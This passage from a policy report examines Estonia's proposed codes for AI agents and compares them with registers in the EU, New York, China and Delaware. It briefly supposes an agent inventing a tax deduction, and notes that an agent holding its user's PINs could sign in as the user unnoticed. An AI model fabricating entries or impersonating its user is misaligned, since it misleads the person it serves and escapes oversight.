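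When an accountant signs in, the tax office's computers can therefore distinguish her from her client and check what the client has allowed her to do and when her authority ends. If the client gives the same job to an AI agent, the computers can identify only the client. The second code is meant to include the agent in the same system.

Suppose a translator in Tartu wants an agent to prepare her tax return. Under the design Ilves describes, it might work like this:

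1. She requests a second code. It has the same format as her personal code but comes from a separate series, perhaps one beginning with 9, and a separate register links it to her.
2. She records a permission that lets the second code view her income and prepare a return until 30 April, but not submit one.
3. The agent signs in under the second code. The tax office can see that the translator is not at the keyboard, and can look up what she has allowed.
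4. She reads the return and submits it herself, under her own code.
5. In May she switches to another company's agent. She keeps the second code and lets the new agent use it.

The code thus identifies whatever software the translator is using at the time. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, who points out that one person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions in a single day. Kotka says that person needs only one separate identity to entrust to them all. American hobbyists likewise put one registration number on all their drones.

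This design makes a sale much easier to record. If the translator sells her agent to a colleague, she keeps her code, as a New York seller keeps the plates, and the colleague connects the agent to his own code. She has to cut off the agent's access to her code first. If she forgets, the colleague's agent could go on acting in her name, and the register would show nothing wrong.

If two of the translator's agents work on the return and one invents a deduction, she will still need their logs to find out which one did.

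### From companies to individuals

The plan shrank over the summer and autumn. At first, it would have let both people and companies register agents, and each person register several. By October, it allowed only individuals to register, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises a report by the public broadcaster ERR.

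The limit's effect depends on whether it applies to agents or to codes. If each person can have one code and use it for several agents, as Ilves described in August, the limit restricts them little. If the register accepts only one agent per person, the translator could register the agent that does her taxes, but the one that books her flights would have to work without a code or use her login, which would recreate the problem the code is supposed to solve.

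Leaving out companies is a larger loss. Michal's examples in June included compiling reports and preparing declarations, which are everyday work for businesses. A shop that used an agent to order stock could not register the agent in its own name. The owner might use her personal code, but the register would then link the company's orders to her. But a first trial with individuals avoids some hard questions, such as which employee may create a company's code and who takes it over when that employee leaves.

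### Objections to the draft

The Ministry of Economic Affairs gave other bodies 12 days to respond to the draft. By 19 October, practitioners, state agencies and lawyers had criticised it, while other ministries had kept quiet, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026) in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia.

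The most detailed criticism that Daily Baltic describes came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, Cybernetica called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, and said it could be dangerous if adopted as written. The company advised the ministries not to approve it, and none had done so by the deadline. The only government body that approved it was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and had announced the plan in June. The ministries' silence is weak evidence of opposition, since 12 days is a short time to study a new kind of identity.

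Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need to be able to prove its identity and sign, with security comparable to that of the ID card or its phone-based equivalents, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper warned that if an agent's security were weaker and its user gave it broad authority, a criminal could attack the agent instead of the person, and the scheme could lower security overall.

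This fits Ilves's description of the personal code. If the number is only an address, the second code also needs a lock, and a lock for software is harder to design. A person confirms each use of an ID card by typing a PIN. An agent that works overnight has to sign in without anyone present, so its key must be stored on a computer the agent can reach, where an intruder might also reach it. Narrow permissions limit the damage. An intruder who took over the translator's agent in step 3 could read her income and spoil a draft, but could not submit it.

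Liina Vahtras, the economy and industry minister, defended the bill by arguing that the state should get involved because people already let agents read their email, review their bank balances and buy flights, sometimes with their credit card details. She also said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name.

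Her second reply answers the headlines about legal rights better than it answers Ansper. An agent that has its user's PINs can still sign in as the user, and no register will show that it has done so. People will probably use the second code only if it is at least as convenient as sharing a login, or if banks and public services start to refuse agents that sign in as people.

### The bill after cabinet approval

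The bill the cabinet approved on 12 November would amend the Public Information Act, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). Its stated aim was still to show whether a person or an agent had acted, and to ensure that an agent's actions were safe, controllable and tied to a particular person. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR trick. In Estonia, a bill approved by the cabinet becomes law only if parliament, the Riigikogu, passes it.

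A register can tie an agent to a person more directly than it can achieve the other aims, but its use to outsiders depends on who may consult it. Daily Baltic reports that authorities could check on whose behalf an agent was acting. A shopkeeper with forty disputed orders might therefore have to persuade an official to look up the code. There would be no code if the customer lived outside Estonia or had never registered.

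### How a public office would check an agent

A separate project at Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) is meant to let institutions such as a tax office or a permit office recognise an agent's authority. It has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028. According to RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the identity plan deals with how a person or business grants authority, while this project deals mainly with how an institution verifies it.

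The project separates three things an agent might do: read information, take an action such as submitting an application, and obtain a person's approval or signature. Permission to read should not imply permission to act, and a human may still have to sign even when an agent is allowed to carry out a task. If the translator's agent may look up her building plans, for example, the planning office should not assume that the agent may also apply for a permit to knock down a wall.

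Estonia's Pääsuke service already manages and checks people's rights to represent others in connected services. RIA will study whether existing tools like this can handle agents and what they lack, then test its findings in one selected service. The project's principles include being able to withdraw an agent's permission, so that the agent can no longer act under it, and to establish later what the agent did and under whose authority.

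If parliament passes the bill quickly, people could receive codes well before the project ends, at a time when few offices may know what to do with them. The early codes would then be like number plates that the police had not yet agreed how to read. It therefore makes sense to start with a small trial, but the government should not judge demand for the codes until people can use them in enough places.

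### Two bills in the US Congress

The AI AGENT Act would register the providers of "custodial user agents" and give a role to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Its wording resembles that of the ACCESS Act, a bill that senators introduced in 2019 to make it easier to leave large social networks. Congress did not pass that bill, which would have let people have a company, called a "custodial third-party agent", manage their accounts if the company first registered with the FTC.

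There are far fewer providers than users, so a register of providers would be easier to keep accurate. It would help a claimant more if providers had to record their customers and name them on request, as car hire firms do. It would not cover people who install free software and run an agent themselves, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

The Stop Rogue AI Act includes an inventory of agents. Whoever keeps the inventory can see which agents exist and can find any that nobody remembers starting. Like a company's internal directory of agents, the inventory helps a shopkeeper only if outsiders can trace an agent's actions to an entry.

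Both proposals are bills, so neither yet obliges anyone to register.

### Systems, developers and algorithms

The AI registers that laws have already created list things other than agents. The European Union's AI Act requires a database of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who can get credit. Before selling such a system, the provider must register itself and the system, giving a name, contact details and the system's purpose. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems from that August to December 2027.

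If an employer in Lyon used an agent to reject job applicants, a rejected applicant could use the database to find the firm that supplied the agent. The database would not normally name the employer, which the applicant would already know. Public authorities, however, must register their own use of a high-risk system, so their entries are the closest thing in the act to a list of keepers. An agent that buys mugs or books flights would not usually count as high-risk and would need no entry.

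Since August 2026, a different part of the act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The rule does not require disclosure of a name.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, giving details of their ownership and a person to contact. This helps a regulator that wants to ask about a model's safety. It adds little for a person harmed by an agent, because these companies are already well known and seldom gave the agent its task.

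China's register looks most like a number plate system. Since March 2022, providers of online services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of certain algorithms with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. These include algorithms that recommend posts, rank search results or generate content. The provider receives a filing number and must display it prominently on its website or app, with a link to the published information. Anyone can use the number to find the company behind the service, but it cannot identify the person using an agent, because every user of the app sees the same number.

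### Companies run by AI

Proposals in Argentina and Delaware concern companies run by AI. As with the A-corp, an agent's victims could sue such a company, and a government could list the company in its existing register.

Delaware shows how little such an entry may reveal. More than a million companies are registered in the state, and many of them do business elsewhere. Each must name a "registered agent", a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company. This company-law term is unrelated to AI agents. The public record does not have to name the company's owners. In March 2025 the US Treasury also exempted American companies from a federal rule that would have made them report their owners to the government.

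A claimant could therefore deliver a lawsuit to an AI-run company in Delaware without learning who had set it up or who received its profits. The owners can also sell their shares without changing the public entry, so control of the company's agents could pass to a stranger while its name stayed the same. The A-corp proposal's rules on disclosing owners and recording sales would close both gaps.

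The table compares Estonia's bill with the official registers in Europe, New York and China. The Estonian entry on changes of owner relies on Ilves's account of the design.

| Scheme | What is registered | Who is named | Compulsory? | Change of owner | Duties on hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's agent code (bill) | A second code for a person's agents | The person | No | Code stays with the person | None announced |
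| EU database | High-risk AI systems | Provider, and any public authority using the system | Yes, for high-risk systems | Provider keeps the entry current | None as hosts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large model developers | Developer and its owners | Yes, for those developers | Developer updates its statement | None as hosts |
| China's algorithm filing | Algorithms in certain online services | Provider | Yes, for those services | Provider reports changes to its filing | None under the filing rule |
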